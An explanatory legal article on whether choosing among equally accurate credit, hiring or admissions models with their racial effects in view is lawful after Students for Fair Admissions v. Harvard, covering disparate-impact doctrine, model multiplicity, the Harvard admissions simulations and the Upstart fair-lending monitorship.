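# Choosing among models with racial effects in view: what Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard means for algorithmic fairness

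## Racial classification, disparate impact and the choice among equally accurate models

Lenders, employers and landlords in the United States use statistical models to predict how applicants will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers can usually build several models that predict about equally well but differ in the shares of Black and white applicants they approve. Some developers compare the models' accuracy and approval rates by race, then adopt the one with the smallest racial gap. The adopted model does not use race as an input and applies the same criteria to every applicant, but the developer considered race when choosing it. Is this practice, called model choice, race discrimination?

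The question became more pressing in June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that two universities had acted unlawfully by giving weight to applicants' race. Much depends on the difference between classifying people by race and being race-conscious. A racial classification is a rule or decision that treats an identified person differently because of their race. A decision is race-conscious if its makers know of or attend to its racial effects, whether or not they classify anyone. Choosing among models with their racial effects in view is plainly race-conscious. It is harder to say whether it is also a racial classification or some other form of intentional discrimination.

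### The constitutional rule

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids state and local governments to deny any person the equal protection of the laws, and courts read an equivalent guarantee into the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government. Neither guarantee binds private banks or employers. But a private body that takes federal money must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is how the constitutional standard came to apply to Harvard.

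When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a use of race narrowly tailored to it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's description of this as "the most demanding test known to constitutional law". Courts are far more lenient toward a facially neutral rule, one that does not mention race and applies the same criteria to everyone.

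The leading case on neutral rules, the Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976), concerned a written exam. Applicants to the District of Columbia police had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test used throughout the federal service. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Scores had some relation to performance in the department's 17-week training course, but nobody had shown that they predicted good police work. The rejected applicants who challenged the test did not allege that anyone had meant to exclude them. An appeals court ruled for them based on the unequal failure rates, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that unequal effects alone do not make a law or official act unconstitutional or trigger strict scrutiny. A challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose.

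Justice Byron White's opinion gave two reasons that also apply to models. A Black applicant who failed Test 21 was in the same position as a white applicant who failed it, since both were held to the same passing score. If unequal effects alone made a law unconstitutional, courts might also have to strike down a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden the poor, and so the average Black person, more heavily.

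A judge may still infer purpose from all the facts together, including a result so lopsided that race is the only likely explanation. A year later, in the zoning case *Arlington Heights*, the Supreme Court listed disproportionate impact and a decision's historical background among the facts that can show racial intent. The decision-maker must have adopted the rule at least partly because of its effect on a racial group. Adopting it despite knowing about that effect is not enough.

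The police department in *Davis* had made special efforts to recruit Black officers, and 44% of its recruits since August 1969 were Black. The Supreme Court treated those efforts as evidence against discrimination, which means that attention to race was not unlawful in itself. But the department had considered race only in outreach and had left its exam, Test 21, unchanged. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether officials could have replaced the exam because of the racial makeup of those who passed.

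### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Private developers are subject mainly to statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers consumer and business credit. All three forbid disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Under a second theory, disparate impact, an organization is liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

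Disparate impact began with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had formerly reserved for white workers. White applicants met these requirements at a much higher rate, which the Court traced to the inferior segregated schools Black workers had attended. Yet employees who met neither requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court did not dispute the lower courts' finding of no intent to discriminate, but it held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business necessity for them.

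A disparate impact claim has three steps. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes them as broadly similar under the three statutes. The claimant first shows that a practice disadvantages a group, typically by comparing selection rates, meaning the share of each group that a model approves, hires or admits. The defendant must then offer a legitimate business justification. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same end with less disparate impact. The Supreme Court added this last step almost in passing in *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), and made it much harder for claimants to satisfy in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). Congress responded in 1991 by writing the framework into Title VII. It did not define an alternative practice, but adopted the law on that point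 as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

The search for alternatives under disparate impact doctrine affects model choice because a company can't tell whether a less discriminatory model exists without comparing the racial effects of several candidates. A company that takes its exposure under *Griggs* seriously will therefore end up looking at race. In the same opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger warned against going too far, writing for the Supreme Court that Congress had outlawed discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority".

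In an August 2026 proposal to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules, HUD treats this tension as a constitutional defect. It argues that the threat of liability pushes organizations to investigate racial outcomes and then to balance them by treating racial groups differently, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids. That argument is easiest to make under Title VI, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that the statute bans only intentional discrimination. HUD also assumes that an organization reduces a racial gap by treating groups differently. A developer who reduces it by switching to another race-blind model applies the same standard to everyone, although HUD could reply that the developer still acted to change a racial outcome.

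Disparate impact no longer has the same legal support under all three statutes. It is part of the text of Title VII. For housing, it rests on case law. Every federal appeals court to address the question before 2013 had accepted it, according to HUD (2023), and the Supreme Court agreed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In January 2026, HUD proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulation and leave interpretation to the courts. Withdrawing the regulation would not undo the 2015 decision.

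Credit law has changed most. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact, which its rules called the "effects test", from Regulation B, the regulation that implements ECOA. The change took effect on July 21, and the CFPB's guide to the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets the old and new wording side by side. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Because the restriction covers intent to advantage people, a lender who picks a model because it approves more Black borrowers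 might have to argue that its criteria are not proxies for race. A smaller gap does not prove that they are, since a model can also narrow a gap by predicting repayment better for the group that an earlier model misjudged.

The National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the CFPB's rule. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a second suit against it on October 29, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Even if the rule survives, courts can reject the agency's reading of the Act. NCLC points out that lenders may also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some states' laws for other credit.

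### Model multiplicity

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), the full version of their argument, rejects an assumption common in writing about algorithms and discrimination, that each prediction problem has one correct model and any move toward fairness must therefore reduce accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that different models can be equally effective at the same task. In 2022 Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas introduced the term model multiplicity for the existence of many models that perform equally well but decide differently about individuals. Two models count as performing equally well if, on the same test data, their scores on the measure that training optimizes differ by no more than a small threshold, ε, which depends on the context.

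Multiplicity arises because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. If a model is wrong about two people out of ten, there are 45 possible pairs it could be wrong about. Not every pattern of mistakes is attainable, since a model can distinguish people only by the information it has about them, but developers routinely come across many equally accurate models.

Suppose that a hypothetical lender tests two models on the records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 white and 200 Black, and that it knows which applicants would repay, 560 white and 120 Black. Model A approves 600 white applicants, of whom 520 would repay, and 60 Black applicants, of whom 50 would repay. Model B approves 580 white applicants, of whom 500 would repay, and 100 Black applicants, of whom 80 would repay.

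| Model and group | Approved | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Total errors | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, white (800) | 600 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 75% |
| A, Black (200) | 60 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 30% |
| B, white (800) | 580 | 60 | 80 | 140 | 72.5% |
| B, Black (200) | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 50% |

Each model makes 200 errors, so each is 80% accurate. The gap in selection rates is 45 percentage points under Model A and 22.5 under Model B. If Model A is the baseline, Model B is a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

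Model A's error rate is 40% for Black applicants and 15% for white applicants, and most of its errors about Black applicants are refusals of people who would have repaid. Model B's error rate is 30% for Black applicants and 17.5% for white applicants. A perfect model would approve 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a gap of 10 points, and Model B comes closer to that result than Model A does.

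Model B approves 40 more Black applicants and 20 fewer white ones. Both models approve 80 white applicants who would default, so the net loss in approvals falls entirely on white applicants who would have repaid, and they are the ones who would have reason to sue.

The lender may also object to Model B, under which it would make 680 loans instead of 660 and have ten more defaults. If a default costs more than a good loan earns, Model B is less profitable despite its equal accuracy. Black and colleagues use accuracy only as a stand-in for whatever measure suits the context, so a lender that measures performance by profit might not consider the two models equivalent.

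Multiplicity can also reduce a racial gap only so far, because two models can disagree about an applicant only if one of them is wrong. Two models that each err on 20% of applicants can disagree about at most 40% of them, and two that each err on 2% can disagree about at most 4%. When a very accurate model has a large racial gap, there is little room to narrow it by choosing another equally accurate model. Black and colleagues accept this limit. They maintain that a less discriminatory model almost always exists and that developers are unlikely to find one unless they search for it, but they don't promise a large reduction.

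### Five uses of race

A developer can "use race" in different ways, and the law does not treat them all the same. Kim (2022) argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, before the Harvard ruling, that courts apply heightened scrutiny only to uses of race that amount to disparate treatment or a racial classification, and that awareness of race alone does not trigger it.

A lender can give its model each applicant's race along with income and debts, and two applicants who are alike in every other respect can then get different answers. Alternatively, it can keep race out of the score and set different cutoffs, say 620 for Black applicants and 640 for white ones, so that race decides whether an applicant who scores 630 gets the loan. Separate cutoffs are clearly a racial classification, and Congress banned them for employment tests in 1991. A race input also lets an individual's race change that person's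 result, but Kim sees a gray area here, with strong arguments that some models may use race at the moment of prediction without disparate treatment.

A developer can instead use race in training only. The training program might, for instance, look for the model that minimizes

error rate + λ × gap in selection rates,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will trade for a smaller gap. The program needs the race of past applicants to compute the gap, but the finished model does not take race as an input and scores new applicants without it.

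In model choice, the developer trains the candidates first and considers race when comparing the finished models, as with A and B. This is mathematically close to training with a penalty, which amounts to an automated comparison of many candidates. Both raise the legal concern that a model may narrow the gap by relying on a feature such as zip code, which is often a proxy for race. With two finished models, a developer can at least examine why one has the smaller gap before adopting it.

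Finally, a developer can use race only for measurement. The developer calculates Model A's selection rates by race, records the gap and deploys Model A regardless, so the outcome of every application stays the same. Kim notes that organizations collect demographic information so routinely that few people remark on it, let alone sue.

Model choice is more open to legal challenge than measurement because it changes results. A white applicant whom Model A would have approved and Model B refuses can argue that the lender adopted Model B for a racial reason. Kim answers that no single correct model exists before the developer considers fairness, so the applicant was never entitled to approval under Model A. This argument is persuasive while the developer is still choosing between the models, but less so once the lender has been using Model A for years and applicants have come to rely on it.

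## The Harvard and North Carolina admissions ruling of 2023

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group founded by the affirmative action opponent Edward Blum, sued Harvard College and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Both universities openly gave some applicants an advantage because of race. They relied on *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court had allowed a law school to count race as one factor among many to obtain the educational benefits of a diverse student body. Both universities won at trial. On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against them, 6–3 in the UNC case and 6–2 in the Harvard case, in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did not take part. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion.

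### How race entered the decisions

By the time of the ruling, Harvard received more than 60,000 applications a year and admitted fewer than 2,000 people. An admissions officer, the "first reader", scored each file on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities and on the strength of the recommendations, then gave an overall score based on their impression of the whole application. The trial court (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019) found that readers could take race into account in the overall score. Harvard did not tell readers in writing to keep race out of the other scores until 2018, when the lawsuit was under way. Readers could also give an applicant a "tip", an extra push for a quality that was hard to score, and racial background was one of the grounds for it.

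A subcommittee for each region then recommended candidates to the full committee of about 40 officers. Roberts noted that the committee opened its meetings by discussing the applicants' racial breakdown, and that the admissions director described the goal as avoiding a dramatic drop in minority admissions from the year before. Members voted on applicants one at a time and afterwards learned the racial composition of the provisionally admitted group. If that group was too large, they trimmed it in a final stage called the "lop". The list of candidates who might be cut gave four facts about each: their race and whether they were a child of alumni, a recruited athlete, or eligible for financial aid.

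Harvard never gave race a fixed weight or recorded the cases in which race decided the outcome. *The Goose and the Gander*, a Texas Law Review comment on the case, treats this vagueness as a deliberate response to earlier Supreme Court rulings, which had struck down a system of fixed points for race but upheld a looser one.

UNC's process was shorter. A reader scored each application, could give the applicant a "plus" for race, and wrote a recommendation that usually stood. A committee of experienced staff then reviewed the provisional decisions and could also consider race.

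To show how much race mattered, Roberts used figures from SFFA's expert, the Duke economist Peter Arcidiacono. Arcidiacono had sorted Harvard applicants into ten equal groups, or deciles, by an index of grades and test scores. A Black applicant in the fourth-lowest decile had a 12.8% chance of admission, compared with 12.7% for an Asian American applicant in the top decile. *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal about Racial Preferences* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) gives the full set of rates, some of which appear below. These rates exclude recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff.

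| Academic decile (10 = highest) | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 41.1% | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 56.1% | 31.3% | 12.7% |

Because Harvard also weighed essays, recommendations and activities, these rates cannot isolate the effect of race. Arcidiacono and colleagues, two of whom had worked for SFFA, therefore fitted a statistical model with about 320 control variables. They estimated that racial preferences more than quadrupled a typical Black applicant's chance of admission, compared with the chance if Harvard had treated the applicant as white.

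For UNC, Roberts cited the second-highest academic quintile, where the university admitted 83% of Black applicants, 58% of white applicants and 47% of Asian applicants. Jackson had pointed to the top of the in-state pool, where it admitted 65 of 67 Black applicants and 1,118 of 1,139 Asian American applicants, about the same share of each. Both were right about the applicants they described. Race could make little difference among the strongest in-state applicants, because UNC admitted nearly all of them. In the fifth decile, where decisions were closer, it admitted 71% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants.

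### The grounds of the decision

The Court applied strict scrutiny because both universities classified individuals by race. Roberts first considered the universities' aims, which were to train future leaders, prepare students for a diverse society and promote understanding between races. He called these aims "commendable" but held that no court could measure them, or tell when a university had reached them and could stop using race. He contrasted them with two interests the Court had already accepted: remedying specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination, and preventing violence in prisons. In those settings, a judge can at least ask whether the use of race is working.

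The racial categories also did not fit the universities' aims. "Asian" combined East Asians and South Asians, "Hispanic" had no settled meaning, and UNC's lawyer could not say how the university classified applicants from the Middle East. Roberts observed that a university counting Hispanic students would prefer a class with 15% of its students from Mexico to one with 10% from several Latin American countries, although the second might be more diverse. Developers often use the same broad categories to compute selection rates. Their comparisons can miss a gap within a category, but the category does not affect any applicant's result.

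Roberts also relied on limits he drew from earlier cases, including the rule that a university may never use race as a "negative". The lower courts had found that Harvard's policy reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. Harvard replied that race could only help an applicant. Roberts rejected this because "college admissions are zero-sum": with a fixed number of places, helping some applicants disadvantages others. His reasoning could be used against a developer, since a model that approves more Black applicants may refuse white applicants whom another model would have approved. But Roberts condemned the universities for giving particular people an advantage because of their race.

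Roberts also objected to stereotyping. He argued that by valuing race in itself, the universities assumed that a Black student could usually offer something that a white student could not.

Finally, the programs had no end point. In *Grutter* the Court had said that it expected racial preferences to be unnecessary within 25 years, but Harvard and UNC set no date. They proposed to stop once they had meaningful representation, and Roberts replied that this would require them to monitor racial shares indefinitely. He cited Harvard's figures for the classes of 2009 to 2018, in which Black students made up 10% to 12% of each class, Hispanic students 8% to 12%, and Asian Americans 17% to 20%. Roberts thought these steady shares suggested that Harvard was aiming for particular numbers, and he called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that stable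 classes were unsurprising because the racial makeup of the applicant pool had also hardly changed.

That exchange is relevant to anyone who tunes a model to keep selection rates at a chosen level. A developer who retrains every year until the approval rate for Black applicants returns to the same figure will produce a record much like Harvard's, even if no model ever takes race as an input. A one-time comparison between two models is harder to describe as racial balancing.

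### Passages that matter for model builders

Roberts wrote that race was "a determinative tip" for a significant percentage of the Black and Hispanic applicants Harvard admitted, a share the trial judge had put at about 45%. The phrase implies a test of whether the decision would change if the applicant's race were different and everything else in the file stayed the same. Harvard conceded that it would for some of its students. A developer can run the same test on a model that takes race as an input. The test can never find a difference in a model without that input, which is one reason some scholars argue that model choice falls outside the ruling. It also can't detect a model's reliance on a close substitute for race.

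Roberts still allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of "how race affected his or her life". His examples were a student who showed courage in overcoming discrimination and one whose heritage led him to take on a leadership role. The university must give credit for the courage or the leadership, treating the student as an individual. Richard Kahlenberg, in *New Avenues for Diversity After Students for Fair Admissions*, infers that a university must apply such criteria consistently. If it rewards Black applicants for overcoming discrimination, it should reward Asian American applicants who did the same. The same reasoning applies to software that scores essays. Software that recognized perseverance in anyone's story would fit the passage, but if it had learned to give higher scores to essays that mention membership in a particular racial group, it would be giving a preference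 for race.

Roberts followed the concession with a warning that universities may not use essays "or other means" to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down. "What cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly," he wrote, quoting a case from 1867. The warning's scope depends on what the universities could not do directly. On the narrower reading, they could not give weight to an individual's race, so the warning covers disguised ways of doing that, such as a secret bonus for essays by Black applicants. On the broader reading, they could not change the racial makeup of a class, so the warning might also cover a race-blind rule adopted for that purpose. Jonathan Feingold defends the narrower reading in *Affirmative Action After SFFA*. It fits the passage better because the programs before the Court all considered the race of individual applicants.

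Nobody in these cases had challenged a neutral rule, and Roberts never said whether an institution may adopt one because of its racial effects. He came closest when he remarked in passing that treating people differently because of skin color is unlike treating them differently because they come from a city or a suburb.

Feingold bases his answer on strict scrutiny, under which courts ask whether a race-neutral alternative could have achieved the same end. In these cases the end was racial diversity, and if seeking diversity were itself forbidden, a neutral way of achieving it would not count as an alternative. He contrasts this with a university that wanted to segregate its students. No neutral method could make that lawful, because the goal itself is unlawful. His argument is strong, but it relies on earlier cases that treated diversity as a compelling interest, and after the 2023 ruling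 it effectively no longer is one. Kahlenberg agrees with Feingold that a goal can lose its compelling status without becoming unlawful, while some conservative lawyers argue that any rule adopted even partly for racial diversity is discrimination by proxy. Suits over selective high schools, filed before the ruling, had already raised that question directly.

Even the winning side had trouble saying what counts as a proxy for race. At oral argument, SFFA's lawyer, Patrick Strawbridge, accepted preferences based on income or geography because they have a justification other than race. He said SFFA would probably oppose "a pure proxy for race", such as a preference for descendants of enslaved people. Yet Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, defended laws of the 1860s that helped freed slaves because "freedman" was a formally race-neutral category.

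### The reach through Title VI

Harvard receives federal financial assistance, so it must comply with Title VI, which forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any program or activity receiving such assistance. The Court had held in earlier cases that a recipient violates Title VI if it discriminates in a way that would violate the Constitution. No party asked the justices to reconsider that rule, so Roberts judged Harvard by the same standard as UNC, a public university.

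Like Harvard, a private university or hospital that accepts federal grants has to satisfy strict scrutiny if it selects students or patients with a model that treats them differently by race. Title VI applies less broadly to many other companies. Federal insurance and guarantees do not count as financial assistance under Title VI, so a bank is not covered merely because the government insures its deposits. Outside fields such as education, health care and housing, Title VI may cover only the plant or office that received the money. It also does not cover most employment decisions, which fall under Title VII. Lenders and employers that Title VI does not cover are still subject to the statutes on credit, housing and employment, which the Court did not interpret in this case.

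Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, would have decided both cases under Title VI alone. He read the statute as forbidding an institution to treat someone worse than a similarly placed person because of race, even if race is only one of several reasons. In his view, the statute makes no exception for a compelling interest, so an institution that intentionally discriminated could not defend itself under strict scrutiny. Gorsuch added that Title VII uses essentially identical terms, and opponents of corporate diversity programs have drawn on that remark. The remark does not bind lower courts, and the majority did not adopt it.

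Gorsuch's reading would weigh heavily against a hiring model that takes race as an input, but its effect on an employer that considers race only in choosing between models is less clear. The chosen model would have given a rejected white applicant the same result if he had been Black and otherwise identical, so to win he would probably have to challenge the employer's decision to adopt the model.

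### Neutral alternatives and the dissents

Several members of the majority wrote approvingly of race-neutral ways to widen access. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated an earlier statement that governments can undo the effects of past discrimination in ways that "do not involve classification by race". Thomas said that universities may favor applicants who are poor or whose parents did not attend college, as long as they do not assume that every member of a minority is disadvantaged. He also praised the University of California and the University of Michigan, which state law bars from using racial preferences, citing figures on the racial diversity of their recent classes. Thomas was judging neutral policies partly by their racial results, though he did not say that a university could adopt one to achieve those results.

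Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Jackson, argued that the Equal Protection Clause had never required the government to ignore race, and that ignoring it in a segregated society makes inequality permanent. She called the essay passage "an attempt to put lipstick on a pig". But she agreed that universities could still use socioeconomic preferences, recruitment drives and plans that admit the top students from every high school, and noted that SFFA had urged such measures.

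In a separate dissent in the UNC case, Jackson traced present gaps in wealth and health to past laws and wrote that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life". Similarly, a developer who removes race from a model's inputs does not remove race's influence on income, address or credit history.

### The Kahlenberg simulations

A university that used race in admissions had to show that no workable race-neutral alternative existed. To prove that Harvard had alternatives, SFFA hired Kahlenberg, a longtime advocate of class-based admissions preferences. He and Arcidiacono used data on Harvard's applicants to model different admission rules and recorded the racial makeup of the students each version admitted.

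One version, Simulation 4, started from Harvard's ratings. It removed the preferences for race, for children of alumni and staff, and for early applicants, but kept the one for athletes. It then gave disadvantaged applicants a boost half as large as the athletes' and admitted the top candidates from each of 33 groups of similar neighborhoods. The Black share of the admitted class of 2019 fell from 13.6% to 10.1%, and the Hispanic share rose from 12.9% to 13.5%.

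Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, tested a different rule that gave a large boost for four signs of disadvantage. It produced a class that was 10% Black and 17% "Hispanic or other." The *Rebuttal Expert Report of Richard D. Kahlenberg* (2018) revised Card's rule, partly because Kahlenberg thought Card's definitions unfairly penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. He added attendance at a disadvantaged high school as a fifth sign and replaced Card's neighborhood income cutoff with an index of income, parents' education and the share of families who spoke another language at home. The result was Simulation 6. Simulation 7 is the same but keeps the preference for early applicants.

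| Harvard's admitted class of 2019 | Actual | Race dropped, nothing added (Card's estimate) | Simulation 6 | Simulation 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | not given | 32% | 33% |
| Black | 14% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Hispanic or other | 14% | 9% | 20% | 19% |
| Asian American | 24% | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| Disadvantaged, by Harvard's label | 18% | not given | 52% | 49% |
| Average SAT score (out of 2400) | 2244 | not given | 2173 | 2180 |

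In a class of 1,679, Simulation 6 admits 70 fewer Black students than Harvard did, 97 more in the Hispanic or other group, 121 more Asian Americans and 135 fewer white students. The number of students who are the first in their family to attend college rises from 120 to 423, and the number of alumni children falls from 259 to 61.

Kahlenberg considered this a success because Black and Hispanic students together made up a slightly larger share than before, and average SAT scores fell only from the 99th percentile to the 98th. Card objected to the earlier versions because of the smaller Black share, the weaker academic profile and the expense, which he put at $62 million a year in additional financial aid for Simulation 4. The trial judge sided with Harvard and found none of SFFA's alternatives workable, citing a weaker class and a drop of about one-third in the number of Black students, according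 to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (2019). The Supreme Court majority did not settle the dispute over alternatives, since it had already rejected Harvard's goals. Gorsuch, though, cited Kahlenberg's evidence that Harvard could "nearly replicate" the racial makeup of its class without using race.

Developers who compare models by their racial effects can point to the work of SFFA's own expert as a precedent of sorts. Using data on applicants' race, he tested several race-neutral rules, looked at the racial makeup each produced, adjusted the criteria and tested again. SFFA offered the results as the lawful alternative to Harvard's practice, and a justice in the majority cited them with approval. It would therefore be odd if the comparison itself were unlawful.

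Critics can reply that SFFA needed the simulations to show, for its lawsuit, that Harvard could manage without racial preferences. No court has held that Harvard could adopt Simulation 6 because of its racial results. The Manhattan Institute (2023), a conservative think tank, points out that supporters of affirmative action see neutral alternatives as a way around bans on it, while opponents use them to prove that diversity is possible without considering race. It also notes that Kahlenberg himself once described wealth and neighborhood poverty as "racialized" measures of socioeconomic status, which would help a challenger argue that they are proxies for race.

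Kahlenberg advises universities to document reasons for each race-neutral policy that are unrelated to its racial effects. A university can say, for example, that it wants more poor students because they have achieved more with fewer resources. But a lender choosing between two equally accurate and profitable models may have no reason to prefer one except its smaller racial gap.

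## The Upstart lending model and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

Lenders rarely let outsiders study how they choose between models and publish the findings. Upstart, an online lending platform, allowed this from 2020 to 2024. Its model uses machine learning and more than 1,500 variables, some of them about education, to predict whether applicants for consumer loans will repay. Under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax acted as an independent monitor. It tested the model for racial disparities and looked for alternatives that would narrow them without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The firm published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

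### Why Upstart agreed to a monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, published loan quotes it had requested on Upstart's website for a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student debt. It changed the applicant's college but kept income, savings and employment the same. As Relman Colfax recounts, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed while the SBPC was collecting them, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. The SBPC disputed this.

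Upstart was then sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their incoming students' average admission test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of its rankings. In July 2020 the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organization, wrote to Upstart that this practice had an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers. Upstart denied wrongdoing but stopped using test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes.

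It also adjusted those incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority. Upstart compared each of these colleges with the average for its category. Suppose graduates of these colleges earned $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $50,000. If one of these colleges had graduates who earned $44,000, it would be 10% above its category's average, so the model would treat it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earned $55,000.

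The adjustment makes it harder to call Upstart's model race-blind, because the rule for preparing the data depends on the racial makeup of colleges. That rule is not facially neutral in the strict sense, even though the model does not receive an applicant's race and Black and white graduates of the same college get the same adjustment. The monitor tested the model after Upstart had made these changes and did not measure their effect.

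The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the SBPC set the terms of the monitorship. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the testing and adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart under the credit and housing discrimination statutes while the agreement lasted. That promise would lapse if Upstart refused a recommendation and did not reverse the refusal within 30 days of being notified. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the public reports describe the methods in detail but omit some of the most important numbers.

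### Approval rates for Black applicants

Upstart decides on a loan in three stages. Its model first predicts the risk that a borrower will default or repay early, which reduces the interest investors receive. A pricing program then converts those predictions into an interest rate. Finally, Upstart offers the loan if the rate is within at least one partner bank's limits.

Relman Colfax found no racial category in the list of inputs that Upstart supplied, and no single input that appeared to be a close proxy for race. The firm could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into a close proxy.

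To compare approval rates, the monitor needed to know applicants' race, which lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record. It used estimates that Upstart already had for its own testing, made with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method uses a person's surname and location to calculate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and 50% of being white counts as half a person in each group. The estimates can be wrong about individuals. For example, a Black applicant who lives in a mostly white area and has a surname common among white people will count mostly as white. The lending model never received these estimates.

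The monitor then calculated the adverse impact ratio:

approval rate for Black applicants ÷ approval rate for white applicants.

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. The monitor decided to look for alternatives whenever the ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. For example, if Upstart approved 50% of white applicants, the ratio would be below 0.90 if it approved fewer than 45% of Black applicants. This threshold is stricter than the 0.80 that federal employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

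The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The public reports do not show how far below. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above the threshold. Relman Colfax did not adjust the ratios for applicants' credit histories or other measures of creditworthiness, because those measures might contribute to a disparity that another model could reduce. The ratios therefore show unequal outcomes, but they do not show that Upstart treated equally creditworthy applicants differently or broke the law.

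The monitor also compared interest rates and found disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were too small to meet its threshold for further investigation. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) incorrectly states that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

Upstart did not deny the gap in approvals. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". That history may explain why a model trained on credit data produces a gap, but it does not show whether a different model could produce a smaller one.

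### How the monitor searched

The monitor built a copy of Upstart's core model, removed different combinations of inputs, and retrained the model on each remaining set using the records of past borrowers. For each set, it also adjusted the hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, to get the most accurate predictions. It then measured each candidate's accuracy and, using the race estimates, its racial disparities. It retrained promising candidates in Upstart's own system to check the results.

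Race affected which inputs the monitor kept and which finished models it preferred. But the candidate models did not use race as an input when learning to predict repayment, and none would have needed a new applicant's race to produce a score. The monitor was choosing among a large number of models, and an optimization program did much of the comparison. A critic could still object that the monitor removed some inputs because of their racial effects.

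Relman Colfax describes a "tailored search", which can find a better model without showing that it is the best available. If such a search finds nothing, a better model may still exist. Black and colleagues write that the monitor searched every possible subset of the inputs, but that cannot be right, since even 50 inputs can form more than a quadrillion subsets.

The monitor tried only different sets of inputs and different settings. Black and colleagues point out that developers can also change the type of model, collect more data or predict a different outcome. In research on tax audits, for example, models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had underpaid.

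The monitor also set conditions to keep a model that helped one group from harming another. It would reject a candidate model that created a new disparity below the 0.90 threshold, significantly worsened an existing one or predicted risk much less accurately for another protected group. In Relman Colfax's example, a model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor could accept that model because the women's ratio would still be well above 0.90.

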